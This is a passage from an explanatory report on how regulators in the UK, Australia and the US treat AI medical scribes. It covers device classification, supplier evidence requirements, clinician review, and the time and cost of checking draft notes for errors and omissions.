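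It is still unclear whether these flags would help clinicians, because the study did not have clinicians review drafts with and without them. If a clinician catches half of all omissions, and a checker independently catches a quarter of the rest, together they would catch about 62%. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same omissions, or if the clinician relied on the checker and read less carefully.

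### The UK: review keeps a scribe outside device rules

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which software counts as a medical device. Its guidance of 29 July, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), covers AI scribes. Under it, a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a visit, draft letters, suggest billing or clinical codes based on what people said, or organise information for the record.

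All five of the MHRA's examples of products that aren't medical devices include review by a clinician. The agency counts a scribe as a device if it saves its own notes without review and orders tests. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is also a device, even if a clinician reviews them and the product carries a disclaimer.

Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose rather than its accuracy. The MHRA describes two scribes that do exactly the same thing, but only one is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe that often leaves out medicines could therefore fall outside the device rules that would apply to a more accurate one advertised with such a claim.

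The MHRA says in its guidance that unintended output, such as fabrications, doesn't by itself give a product a medical purpose. But it expects makers to reduce known risks through design before relying on warnings, which it calls "the lowest level of risk reduction". It doesn't describe how to enforce this for products that aren't devices, and their safe use is outside the guidance's scope.

Under the guidance, a scribe can also remind the clinician about potentially missing data without counting as a medical device, as long as it adds no new clinical recommendations. A prompt such as "the patient mentioned warfarin, but it isn't on the list" seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a prompt can say the doctor forgot to ask about allergies, because NHS England wants suppliers to limit how far scribes are used to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the product isn't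 registered as a device.

The July guidance relaxed a requirement in NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), which required suppliers to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, and show how they monitored safety after launch. The Royal College of Physicians criticised the change in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice technologies as medical devices*. Class I registration doesn't involve certification by an outside body, so it was never strong proof of accuracy. But device makers must monitor their products and report serious incidents to the regulator, which could help fill the gap in data about harm.

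BMJ Group reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge how accurate the products are without training them to do so. In their letter, NHS England and the MHRA acknowledge part of the problem. They make users responsible for reviewing the output, but also tell hospital boards to train staff and consider automation bias. They don't ask boards to measure how many errors their clinicians catch.

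### What NHS England asks suppliers for

NHS England advises hospitals to find out what evidence a supplier has about its product's accuracy, including the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". The guidance sets no maximum rate. It also doesn't specify how suppliers should count errors, so hospitals need to ask what review standard the supplier used and what denominator it used for any percentage.

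To appear on NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, suppliers must submit a document covering their model's accuracy, limits and bias. NHS England checks that the application is complete but doesn't endorse the products. The registry, which listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, states that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A separate clinical safety standard requires suppliers of all digital health products, including those that aren't medical devices, to document the risks and how they manage them.

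### Australia and the United States

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also considers what the maker intends the software to do (*Software and AI compliance and reforms*, 2026). The TGA says a scribe is likely to be a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests, prioritises patients, or generates clinical conclusions. Makers must then enter it in a national register before supplying it, unless an exemption applies.

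GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* explains when an AI scribe counts as a medical device. If the doctor says "this is gastroenteritis" and the scribe writes it down, the scribe is only recording. If the doctor names no diagnosis and the product is meant to work one out from the symptoms, it is a medical device.

That distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes a TGA report in which users said scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond their stated purpose. Australia's rule could bring those products under regulation, but it wouldn't cover a simple scribe whose main fault is leaving out medicines.

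The position of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is less clear. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation in 2016, and the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026. The law firm Frier Levitt says the new guidance doesn't directly address clinical documentation assistants. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has previously treated some software that helps with documentation as administrative support, but the agency's view of the full range of tools remains unclear.

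In the US, the main official check on an ordinary scribe's note is the Medicare rule that the responsible clinician must review and sign it. Like the UK's approach, this rule requires a review but not a test of whether the review catches mistakes. None of the three countries' device rules sets a maximum error rate for ordinary scribes.

GAO found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are, and concluded that policymakers need more information to decide how much oversight is appropriate. In its short briefing on the technology, which it states is "not an audit product", GAO asks what information would help to reduce mistakes but doesn't recommend a rule.

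### What the extra checking costs

A scribe saves no time if the clinician spends as long checking a note as they would have spent writing it. The time a clinic can spend on checking therefore depends on how much time the scribe saves, and estimates of that differ widely. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) forecasts savings of up to two or three minutes per consultation. The five-centre study that Mass General Brigham helped to lead found a saving of 16 minutes, which is 48 seconds a visit for a clinician with 20 visits.

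If the five-question checklist added 30 seconds to each review, it would take 10 minutes a day. That would use up most of the 16 minutes saved at the American rate. If the scribe saved two minutes per visit, as NHS England hopes, the clinician would still save 30 minutes a day after completing the checklists.

Automated checking costs money instead, and false alarms take up clinicians' time. At the paper's prices, checking 20 notes a day for 200 days would cost about $1,800 a year per clinician with the four-step method, or about $180 with the single prompt. If the four-step method wrongly flagged 2.7% of notes, the clinician would see a false alarm about once every two days. The method flagged 22.4% of real scribes' notes that had no confirmed error, and at that rate there could be about four false alarms a day. Because each flag identifies a specific fact, the clinician could dismiss most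 of them quickly, while a flag that only prompted a reread of the note would take longer.

Pilots and audits spread the work of catching errors across many clinicians, but someone still has to run them. GAO warns that small practices and poorly funded hospitals may lack the money and technical support to adopt scribes. Those that adopt them may struggle to check a vendor's claims, and would then rely even more on clinicians to review the notes.

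A scribe could be worth having even if careful review used up all the time it saved, because it might still reduce burnout, as DAX Copilot did in the UCLA trial. But hospitals may want to use that time for more appointments. NHS England says the time saved could let clinicians see more patients, and its July letter lists extra appointments among the benefits. If hospitals do this, clinicians will have more drafts to review without any extra time to do it.
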